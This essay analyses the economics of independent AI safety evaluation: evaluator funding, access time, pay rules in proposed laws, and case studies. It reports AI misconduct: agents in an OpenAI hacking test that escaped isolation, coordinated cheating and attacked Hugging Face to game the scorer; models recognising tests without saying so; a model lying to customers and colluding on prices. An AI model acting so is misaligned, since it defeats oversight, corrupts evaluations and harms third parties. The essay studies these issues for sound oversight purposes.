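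Testing an open-weight model after release is much less useful for preventing misuse than testing it before, because the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded. So an invitation to test before release matters most for open-weight models, even though outsiders can test them most freely afterward.

Outside evaluators often test Chinese models for everyday harms. Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders most often studied American models, particularly GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3, followed by several versions of Alibaba's Qwen. They think this mainly reflects the models' popularity. GPT-4 is closed and the others are open-weight, so researchers working on bias evidently don't need the weights. They can prompt a public model and publish its responses.

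Foreign evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities also face legal barriers that a higher fee wouldn't remove. Brundage and colleagues point out that China restricts transfers of important data abroad, while US investment reviews and export controls can block foreign access.

Governments also test models together, but not all of them control the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined three joint exercises by an international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, began by annotating data and later built tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record that it ran a model itself. The paper also examined 12 African evaluation projects, in which teams that designed the tests but relied on others for computing, funding or model access were at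 most partly independent. Who owns the computers may therefore explain some gaps in the languages and countries that tests cover.

### What evaluators specialise in and who pays them

Besides METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, the specialist evaluators include Irregular, which works on security, and Transluce, a nonprofit that emphasises methods for examining a model's internal workings. Most of these organisations are small. Brundage and colleagues estimated that Apollo had 15 to 20 staff and METR 21 to 50, compared with more than 100 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute, which has £66 million a year. An organisation with 20 specialists in deception can't start testing for chemical weapons within a month, even if a client offers to double its fee.

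METR, which relies on donations instead of fees, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access and tokens. It occasionally tests released models without involving the developer. Its rules on donations seem to have become stricter. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, described it as open to donations from AI companies' employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR now refuses donations from the leading companies' staff.

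Adan and colleagues distinguish grants from free credits when they judge who controls an evaluator's resources. An evaluator keeps a grant for the period it covers, but a company can withdraw credits at any time. By that standard, METR controls its payroll but not its access to unreleased models.

Like SecureBio, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI capabilities, charges developers for some of its work. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists Google DeepMind and OpenAI among its clients, for projects such as model evaluations and an audit of test data. The page may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000, so most of the listed projects are probably larger than that.

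Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark shows how the need for money can affect a hard test. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch AI approached several potential funders for this set of very difficult mathematics problems and then partnered with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 questions, owns them, and can see all the questions and solutions except for a holdout set of 50. A developer has an obvious commercial use for a test of mathematical ability, but it may be less keen to buy an equally expensive test that could delay its next release.

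### Access and testing time

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators often get far less. For example, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

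Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks of access can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can run existing question sets and try familiar attacks, but they usually can't design a new test, build special software for the model or repeat a test that failed. Short access therefore favours hazards that already have a good test.

Technical problems reduce the time available for testing. Brundage and colleagues report that some bugs appear only after a test has run for hours, that limits on the number of requests can be very low, and that developers sometimes update a model partway through, invalidating earlier results. Two days lost to such problems are 40% of a five-day testing period but only 10% of a 20-day one.

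Developers have reasons to keep access short. Charnock and colleagues note that longer evaluations take up employees' time and may delay a release, and that a model can change so much in 20 business days that the tested version no longer resembles the released one.

Looking inside a model can reveal hazards that question-and-answer testing can't reliably detect, such as suppressed abilities or dangerous knowledge that the developer failed to remove. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* attributes developers' refusal to grant this access to fear of exposing trade secrets, and proposes secure hardware that would let evaluators take measurements without seeing the weights. That fear has some basis, since METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information.

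Evaluators also rarely see how a developer uses AI internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an exception, in which one METR staff member spent three weeks red-teaming some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving embedded evaluators about as much access as the company's own risk teams have. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, but fears that auditors who work and drink with a company's staff will find it hard to criticise them (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

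### The price of scarce expertise

Evaluators compete for staff with the companies they evaluate. Barnes wrote that fundraising partly limits METR's hiring, especially because AI companies' pay has risen fast. AVERI's plan to raise $13 million for 14 staff over two years works out at about $460,000 per person per year for pay and all other costs.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a reason to expect good tests to become more expensive as models improve. In their model, the usefulness of a set of test questions is

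*B* = Σ *ω*ⱼ × φ(*θ*ⱼ − *c*) × (1 − *z*ⱼ)

Each question *j* has a weight *ω*ⱼ, a difficulty *θ*ⱼ and a value *z*ⱼ, from 0 to 1, for how far developers or their models have already learned to predict it. The best models have ability *c*. The function φ is highest when a question's difficulty matches *c*, because evaluators can't use a question to tell models apart if every model gets it right or every model gets it wrong.

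Suppose a test has 100 equally weighted questions, of which 90 have become so easy that their φ is 0 and the other 10 have a φ of 1. The test's usefulness is 10. If five of the hard questions leak into the models' training data, it falls to 5. Replacing the leaked questions takes experts who can write questions at the limit of what the models can do, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty.

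They also show that a company that sells tests would spend too little on them, because it stops spending when its own share of the benefit from one more dollar falls below a dollar. If $100,000 of expert time would produce $300,000 of benefit to society, but the company can capture only 20% of that, it would take in only $60,000, so it won't do the work.

To check that expert judgement is scarce, Esposito and Zhang used data on more than 1,000 credentialed professionals from micro1, a labour platform. They found that evaluation work pays more when it requires a lot of judgement and is hard to reduce to rules. This supports their assumption about rising costs, but their model is about measuring capabilities in general and doesn't show that safety evaluators have turned down work because experts cost too much.

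### Weighing the explanations

These records can't show whether higher fees would have filled any of the gaps. Answering that would require a record of offers and refusals, but system cards cover only completed work. Data on funders can show that a developer gave an evaluator money, but not the fee for a particular test or whether there was one.

METR's work is some evidence that fees alone don't explain which hazards evaluators test. METR takes no payment for evaluations and still works on loss of control, one of the hardest hazards to test. But money does limit its hiring, so the total amount an evaluator can raise may affect coverage a lot even if the fee for each case doesn't.

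Evaluators' missions and funders' priorities probably explain more about which hazards get attention than fees do, although the two are hard to separate because funders choose organisations whose missions they like. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, invited proposals for better capability evaluations because it thought the existing ones weren't on track to fill the role AI policy was giving them. An evaluator applying for this money had a reason to propose capability tests regardless of what developers were paying.

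A clearer example is manipulation by AI, where a legal deadline and grants brought in more testers. The EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law, needed ways to measure manipulation before new powers took effect in August 2026. Founders Pledge gave Apart Research $200,000 towards a six-month effort to develop them, and also funded FAR.AI's evaluations for the Office. A higher fee might have had the same effect, but nobody tried that separately.

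Some models seem to get more pre-release testing than others mainly because their developers invite it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that the right mix of internal and outside assessment depends on how close a model is to a dangerous threshold, how the developer will deploy it, what expertise the company already has and which risks the company is concerned about. These criteria are sensible, but the developer applies them, so a company that believes its own biology team is excellent may never ask outsiders to test for biological hazards.

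Open-weight models are a partial test of this explanation, since anyone can study them after release without an invitation. If invitations were the only obstacle, these models should get at least as much outside safety testing as closed ones. They do get many studies of everyday harms and some government tests, but the deeper work on deception and loss of control has mostly involved a few American companies that cooperate with evaluators. Access could still explain part of the difference, because open weights don't come with training details, helpful staff or free computing power. Evaluators who worry about catastrophe also have good reason to start with the most capable models, which are mostly closed.

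Nobody yet has a reliable way to evaluate some hazards. Reuel and colleagues blame this for the sparse reporting on privacy and data labour, and one developer told them that designing new frameworks is extremely time-consuming. Testing for deception poses a similar problem. Krywko reports that in August 2026 Transluce found that leading models behave somewhat differently depending on who the user seems to be. The effects were small on average, but models gave employees of AI companies more cautious answers. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had identified the user, but newer models' reasoning doesn't. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

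Apollo Research and AVERI have called for access to models' internals, partly to deal with models that recognise tests, according to the AI Evaluation Digest. Money could also fund research on better methods, but a higher fee for a one-week engagement probably wouldn't, because the report would be due before the research could produce useful results.

### Attention and dramatic results

Attention can also influence what evaluators choose to test, even when fees stay the same. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht distinguishes capability evaluations, which show what a model can do, from propensity evaluations, which show what it is likely to do. He argues that the media, founders and social media reward evaluators for discovering that a model can do something new and frightening. A careful estimate of how often the model does it gets little extra attention, since a 1% rate makes almost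 as good a headline as a 50% rate.

A dramatic demonstration is also cheaper than a precise rate. One success is enough to show that a model can sabotage a task. Estimating how often it happens takes many attempts, because the standard error of a rate *p* measured over *n* independent attempts is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If the true rate is 1%, 100 attempts give a standard error of about 1 percentage point, as large as the rate. Reducing the error to 0.1 points takes about 10,000 attempts, each of which may need a realistic setting and someone to check the result.

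Leicht adds that alarming results can help developers. A finding that a model can plan a cyberattack also advertises the model's capabilities. Developers can encourage such findings by choosing which evaluators get access and which results to feature in a system card. In the acceptance model, attention is part of *G*, the evaluator's reputational gain, so an evaluator on a flat fee would still prefer the test whose results would attract more attention.

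This argument is plausible, but Leicht doesn't measure how evaluators divide their time. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators with non-public information were increasingly testing propensities, which suggests that the incentive to seek attention hasn't prevented this work. Propensity results can also attract headlines, especially if they involve deception. The incentive may therefore discourage dull tests, such as checking whether a known safeguard still works after a minor update, more than it discourages propensity testing as a whole.

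Donors who care about a problem can pay for tests that neither the media nor developers would reward. Leicht himself says that safety-focused funding lets evaluators look further ahead than commercial funding would. METR calls independent funding crucial for pursuing the most promising research. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, for work that includes evaluating monitoring systems and investigating AI incidents. In July it had described how outsiders could investigate a model's propensities after an agent defied its users' intentions. Such investigations can be slow, and the developer involved may not want to pay for them.

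Grants don't completely remove the incentive to seek striking results, because donors can be drawn to them too. Leicht also sees a political drawback to relying on grants, because some of the funders that support evaluators also support groups lobbying for mandatory evaluations. He suggests moving towards for-profit evaluators, with governments and civil society groups that have no stake in the industry deciding what to commission. Those evaluators would be harder to accuse of lobbying for their own work, but they would run slow, unglamorous tests only if one of these customers would pay for them.

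## Engagements refused, limited or left without a verdict

System cards mostly list completed evaluations. A few evaluators have publicly explained why they narrowed an engagement or ended it without a verdict, and their accounts are the most direct evidence of the obstacles evaluators face. These accounts probably understate the importance of fees. An evaluator that turns down a job because the fee is too low has little reason to announce it, and several of those that do speak publicly are backed by donors or a government.

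### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

In January 2026 Apollo Research tested an unreleased Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, for alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic didn't mention payment in its account of the engagement. Apollo received early versions of the model on 24 and 26 January. It found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often stated that it might be in a test. Apollo thought it would learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would have taken significant time to develop, so it decided not to give a formal assessment.

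Anthropic's system card for the model includes a summary, co-written by Apollo, that explains the decision and cautions readers not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a LessWrong post, complained that Anthropic had buried the episode as a procedural footnote when it should have been an alarm. That seems a little unfair, since Anthropic gave the episode its own section and said it wanted to keep working with outsiders on the problem.

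The main obstacle was the lack of a suitable method, followed by a lack of time. Apollo had already taken the case, so it wasn't avoiding a hard one. It could have run its usual scenarios and truthfully reported finding nothing egregious, which many readers would have taken as a good result. It declined, apparently on principle. A higher fee for this engagement probably wouldn't have changed much, because the missing experiments needed development time more than extra staff. Money might have helped a year earlier, by paying for research on tests that models don't recognise as tests.

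If a model recognises tests, its good results are more doubtful than its bad ones. Andon Labs tested how well the same model could run a simulated vending-machine business, and reported that the model colluded on prices and lied to customers about refunds. Those results are informative even if the model suspected a test. However, its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise profits, so the results may be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

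### Three days at the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic also gave UK AISI an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to test for misalignment as it saw fit. UK AISI, which has its own public budget, spent three working days on the model and focused on whether it would sabotage AI safety research if Anthropic used it internally. The institute found no sabotage. It also compared the model's ability to recognise tests with that of two earlier Claude models.

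| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the test when shown a test and a real conversation | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Refuses to help with safety research | 62% | 60% | 26% |

The new model mentioned tests less often than its predecessors but identified them more accurately when asked (guessing would score 50%). Anthropic's own researchers also found that the model often recognised tests without mentioning it. An evaluator that relied on the model's comments would therefore have wrongly concluded that test recognition was declining.

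Apollo saw a lot of these comments and UK AISI saw few. The two organisations used different scenarios, and possibly different versions of the model, so their results don't contradict each other. The difference suggests that how much this problem spoils a test depends partly on how the evaluator built the test.

UK AISI published its findings in Anthropic's system card with their limitations. The model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it was confident it would not be caught. It might also have behaved well because it recognised the tests. The institute had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

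More money can deal with some of these limitations. If an evaluator sees no sabotage in *n* independent attempts, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate in such scenarios is below

3 / *n*

With 300 attempts, the limit is 1%. If the model recognises 45% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only 165 attempts are informative, and the limit rises to about 1.8%. The evaluator can bring it back to 1% by paying for about 250 more attempts, but more attempts won't help if the model recognises every scenario in which sabotage would matter.

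UK AISI's short access explains the test's narrow scope, and its method explains the caveats. Nothing suggests that the institute lacked money for this test. It faced much the same difficulty as Apollo and chose to publish what it had seen. Apollo's choice and the institute's both seem defensible, as long as readers notice that "no sabotage on these tasks" is a much weaker claim than "this model won't sabotage research".

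METR (2026) instead reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for the same model, with access to the unredacted text, and assessed whether Anthropic's redactions were justified. This kind of document review does not require a test that the model fails to recognise as a test, but it depends heavily on evidence that the developer collected.

### SecureBio's four days with Astra

SecureBio agreed to assess the biological capabilities of OpenAI's Astra model before its public release in 2026. NPR didn't report who paid for the assessment. SecureBio and OpenAI had agreed on five business days, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its work, but it then received only four days. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. According to the disclosure, the standard states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

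Limited access clearly explains the smaller scope. SecureBio had the staff and the tests, as its earlier work for OpenAI shows. In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio found that a version of the model without safeguards could identify a way around certain systems that screen synthetic DNA orders, though the method would be inconvenient for an attacker. A finding like this requires multi-step tasks as well as question sets, and the multi-step tasks are an obvious thing to drop when time is short.

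Charging the developer for withheld days probably wouldn't have gained SecureBio much more access. Suppose, with invented figures, that the contract charged $20,000 for each of the 20 recommended days the developer withheld. Giving only four days of access would cost the developer an extra $320,000, but releasing its model 16 business days sooner is probably worth many times that to a large AI company. The charge would still compensate SecureBio for the awkward schedule.

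SecureBio could also have refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power, so evaluators can only decide how much dignity to keep in the terms they accept. But if SecureBio had refused, Astra might have had less outside biological testing, or none, and the public wouldn't have learned how little time the company allowed.

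### METR's review of the OpenAI incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which AI agents must break into a target program through a specified flaw. Many of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave each other messages and used it to look for ways to cheat. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked.

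OpenAI agreed to let two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. The two sides agreed on seven questions, on matters such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had published as a template for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

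The team left out some of METR's own model questions. It didn't investigate whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation was also out of scope.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimated that it used about $400,000 worth in six days. That is about 3% of the $13.6 million in total contributions that CNBC (2026) reported METR received in 2024. Far fewer organisations could have afforded the work if they had needed to pay for the computing.

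This support also affected the method, because the credits were for GPT-5.6 Sol and the team used agents running on that model to read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues found that their analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and couldn't rule out that the model had lied to them. A cash grant would have let the team consider another company's model, though OpenAI might not have allowed the transcripts to leave its systems.

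OpenAI planned a single two-day visit but invited the team back twice, raising the limit on the team's analysis each time. It provided many more transcripts for the third visit.

| Visit in 2026 | Agent transcripts available | Analysis limit, in tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 285 | 40 million |
| 5 to 6 August | About 285 | 180 million |
| 15 to 16 August | About 1,300 | 400 million |

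The team also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, but it couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure for itself or run the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said it had shut down and encrypted.

The extra visits improved the investigators' understanding. Until the third visit, for example, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that had coordinated much of the cheating. OpenAI arranged that visit because the team's second draft had noted that its data were incomplete. Stating limitations can therefore get an evaluator more access, at least when no release date is approaching. SecureBio's disclosure about Astra, by contrast, could only inform readers afterwards.

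METR published the report on 26 August. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas the private version had more than 100. The investigators wrote that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

They also admitted, unusually for this field, that knowing a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stood by their substantive conclusions. An evaluator that charges nothing can therefore still soften its wording because it wants to be invited again.

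OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* presents the review as a third-party assessment that informed the company's own analysis. The investigators didn't see that report before OpenAI published it, and their job didn't include checking its claims. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have.

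In this case, the limits came from access and the agreed scope. Donations paid for the staff, and OpenAI supplied the computing power. A fee might have paid for a larger team, which would have helped with the reading, but OpenAI would still have decided which questions the evaluators could ask.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The incident helped start a push for evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September 2026. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Later that month, several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord that included working with an outside evaluator.

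Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, are to test safeguards and assess whether Anthropic's models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for this directly, which it justified by the importance and urgency of the work. It said that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. The evaluators' access is meant to resemble an employee's, but Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. The autumn announcements of the arrangement didn't include any findings.

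Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's products. In December, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture to bring its Claude models to large companies, and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. A finding that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's sales as well as Anthropic's. When NPR asked about this potential conflict, Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which didn't address it, and Anthropic didn't respond.

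This shows how money can determine who gets the work. Anthropic wanted evaluators quickly and was willing to pay, and a large consulting firm could supply them. METR is much smaller and won't take Anthropic's money. In an announcement reported by CNBC, Anthropic said METR and other nonprofits were discussing pilots of some "elements" of embedded evaluation, which they would fund themselves. None of this shows that Faculty will be lenient, and its staff work in a different part of the firm from those who sell Claude.

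Embedding evaluators in AI companies could remove several of the obstacles in the earlier cases. An embedded evaluator doesn't have to finish its tests in the four days before a release, and can follow up an odd result without negotiating a new contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and access to any information the evaluator requests unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse. The company could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluator would keep editorial control. These terms are considerably stronger than METR's terms at OpenAI.

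If the developer pays, though, a continuous contract makes the evaluator more dependent on that developer. Suppose an organisation of 20 people places five of them inside one company for a year. At the roughly $460,000 per person that AVERI budgeted, the contract would be worth $2.3 million, a quarter of the organisation's income. Losing a one-week engagement would hurt it much less. The paper also suggests cooling-off periods to protect trade secrets. If these kept staff from working at rival developers for a while, a small evaluator might have to choose which company to specialise in.

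### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said that it gave no details and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had raised safety concerns. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied.

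OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in an open letter. The company also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

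Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an employee could answer an evaluator's questions in good faith and still break a rule about what to share. The dispute matters either way because evaluators depend on staff to explain what the data mean. METR's team needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how the datasets had been put together. If employees now fear that a candid answer could get them fired, evaluators will learn less, whatever the fee. Balesni, who is not a neutral witness, reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

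The sensible remedy is to agree, before the work starts, on what staff may share and with whom. This would protect employees who follow the agreement and make real leaks easier to identify. Balesni also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI replied that close collaboration with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its work.

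### What evaluators told reporters

In interviews from the autumn of 2026, evaluators and people close to the field complained more about time, bargaining power and methods than about low fees. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that transparency was quite poor overall. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very hard to make results informative outside the specific settings tested. But he thought there was fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they aren't pursuing some long-term goal beyond it.

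The main exception concerned who pays, rather than how much. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field lacks a viable business model, and that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder whether it will lose business. In the acceptance model, that loss of future work is part of *L*.

Commercial money is also reaching the field, but not necessarily for hard safety cases. Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how well models perform industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Customers can use its results to choose a product. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), an executive at the contractor Booz Allen said that many evaluations measure only performance and omit questions such as how often a model writes insecure software.

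Some people worry as much about evaluators' personal ties as about money. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, though METR said he did so after the investigation had ended. METR has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

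Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers. In a field this small, an evaluator that excluded everyone with such ties might have nobody left who could do the hardest tests. METR's stated policy is to weigh the skills a project needs against the potential for bias.

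These interviews are weak evidence of how often fees decide which work evaluators take on. Reporters mostly spoke to leaders, policy staff and academics, some of whom were campaigning for particular reforms. Someone who had quietly turned down an underpaid contract would have been harder to find and less likely to agree to an interview.

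## How laws, standards and proposals would pay evaluators

Most of the payment rules that lawmakers and researchers proposed in 2026 would keep an evaluator's pay independent of its verdict. The rules differ on who should pay and who should choose the evaluator, and only one explains how to charge more for difficult work. None would clearly stop an evaluator from turning down a hard case.

Two of the rules are state laws. Illinois's SB 315 requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the results, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. California's SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) creates a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations (IVOs), evaluators that a government has licensed or designated. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER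 Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Researchers have proposed pooled funds instead. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) would legally require AI companies to pay into a fund that assigns and pays the evaluators. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed an industry fund in Tech Policy Press a year earlier.

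In the table, "yes" under refusal means that nothing in the published terms obliges an evaluator to accept work.

| Rule | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | How the price reflects difficulty | Can the evaluator refuse? | Can pay depend on results? | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | By negotiation | Yes | No | No named authority |
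| California SB 813 | Whoever hires the IVO | Whoever hires the IVO | "Reasonable market rates" | Yes | No | A state agency, which can suspend an IVO |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer | Developer | By negotiation | Usually | Not for compliance auditors; undecided for IVOs | Commerce Department, which can order repeat assessments |
| White House accord | Company | Company | No rule | Yes | No rule | A committee of the company's board |
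| Kalkar and colleagues' fund | Companies, by law | Fund administrator | Company fees follow workload and complexity; evaluators bid | By not bidding | No | An oversight body, with a reserve for repeat tests |
| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | Companies, in proportion to AI spending | The fund | No rule | Yes | No rule | Accreditation bodies, in the long run |

### Auditors hired by the developer

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Laws in California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. The Illinois requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer grows large enough to qualify, whichever is later. Apart from the fee, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest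 in each other.

The developer and the auditor negotiate the price, so an auditor can charge more for a hard case. The legal duty to be audited strengthens the auditor's position, because a developer that nobody will audit breaks the law. But the fines are a fairly weak threat. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a thorough audit would cost a developer $2 million in fees and staff time, a first fine would cost less than the audit, though the bad publicity might cost more.

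The developer also chooses among the willing auditors. Suppose one offers to investigate for $800,000 and another offers to review the documents for $200,000. If both count as competent, the developer has an obvious reason to choose the cheaper one. Many plants in Gujarat made similar choices before the experiment there.

The scope of the Illinois audit makes the cheaper option easier to defend. The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, much of which is about writing and following a safety framework. If the framework promises only question-and-answer tests for biological risk, the auditor can confirm that the developer ran them and not attempt any harder tests.

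California doesn't require developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), so a developer with a troublesome model can go without one. IVOs may charge the company they assess "reasonable market rates", which the law doesn't define. A surcharge for difficult work would presumably be allowed if evaluators commonly charged one, but the state will struggle to find out whether they do while most contracts are confidential.

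California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write procedures for suspending IVOs. It must consider conflicts of interest, misleading statements, poor documentation and several other failings, but refusing hard cases isn't among them. Each IVO will report annually on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. If the agency also asked how many engagements each IVO had declined and why, it would start a record of refusals, which the field lacks.

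### Licences in the federal bill

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a third party every year to audit whether it follows its own safety framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire an IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The IVO would report at least every six months.

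LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as introduced in July and pending in committee. If Congress passed it, states could no longer impose their own catastrophic-risk audit requirements on developers, so it would probably override the Illinois requirement.

Under the bill, a developer can't make "any payment, or the amount of any payment" to a compliance auditor depend on the audit's results. Like OpenAI's and SecureBio's similar rule, this allows a higher fee for harder work but not a bounty for particular findings. IVOs do the more difficult work, but the bill has no such rule for them and leaves the matter to conflict-of-interest regulations that the Commerce Department would write.

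The bill does penalise IVOs for misses. The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models that the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make. This resembles the vigilant incentives described earlier, except that the IVO loses its future income instead of a fee.

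Suppose a licence is worth a hypothetical $3 million in future profit. As in the earlier example, the chance of a miss that is later discovered is 1.5% in an easy case and 15% in a hard one. The expected loss is then $45,000 for the easy case and $450,000 for the hard one, so the IVO would need an extra $405,000 to accept the hard case, plus payment for any extra work.

The exception gives IVOs a reason to report the problems they find, but it may not protect an IVO that reports it couldn't reach a conclusion. An IVO that can't tell whether a model is sandbagging must describe this limitation in its report, but that isn't the same as identifying a failure. Unless the department decides that describing the limitation is enough to qualify for the exception, IVOs will have a reason to avoid models that recognise tests.

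A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving a model it had assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The lower legal risk should make IVOs more willing to take hard cases, but the immunity would also remove a financial reason to be careful.

### When every evaluator is busy

Developers wouldn't have to hire an IVO until a year after the department first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement". One small IVO with room for a single client would start that one-year period for every very large developer. After that, a developer without an IVO could owe up to $1 million for each day of the violation, or up to $90 million if it searched for 90 days. It would therefore have a much stronger reason than an Illinois developer to keep raising its offer until an IVO accepted.

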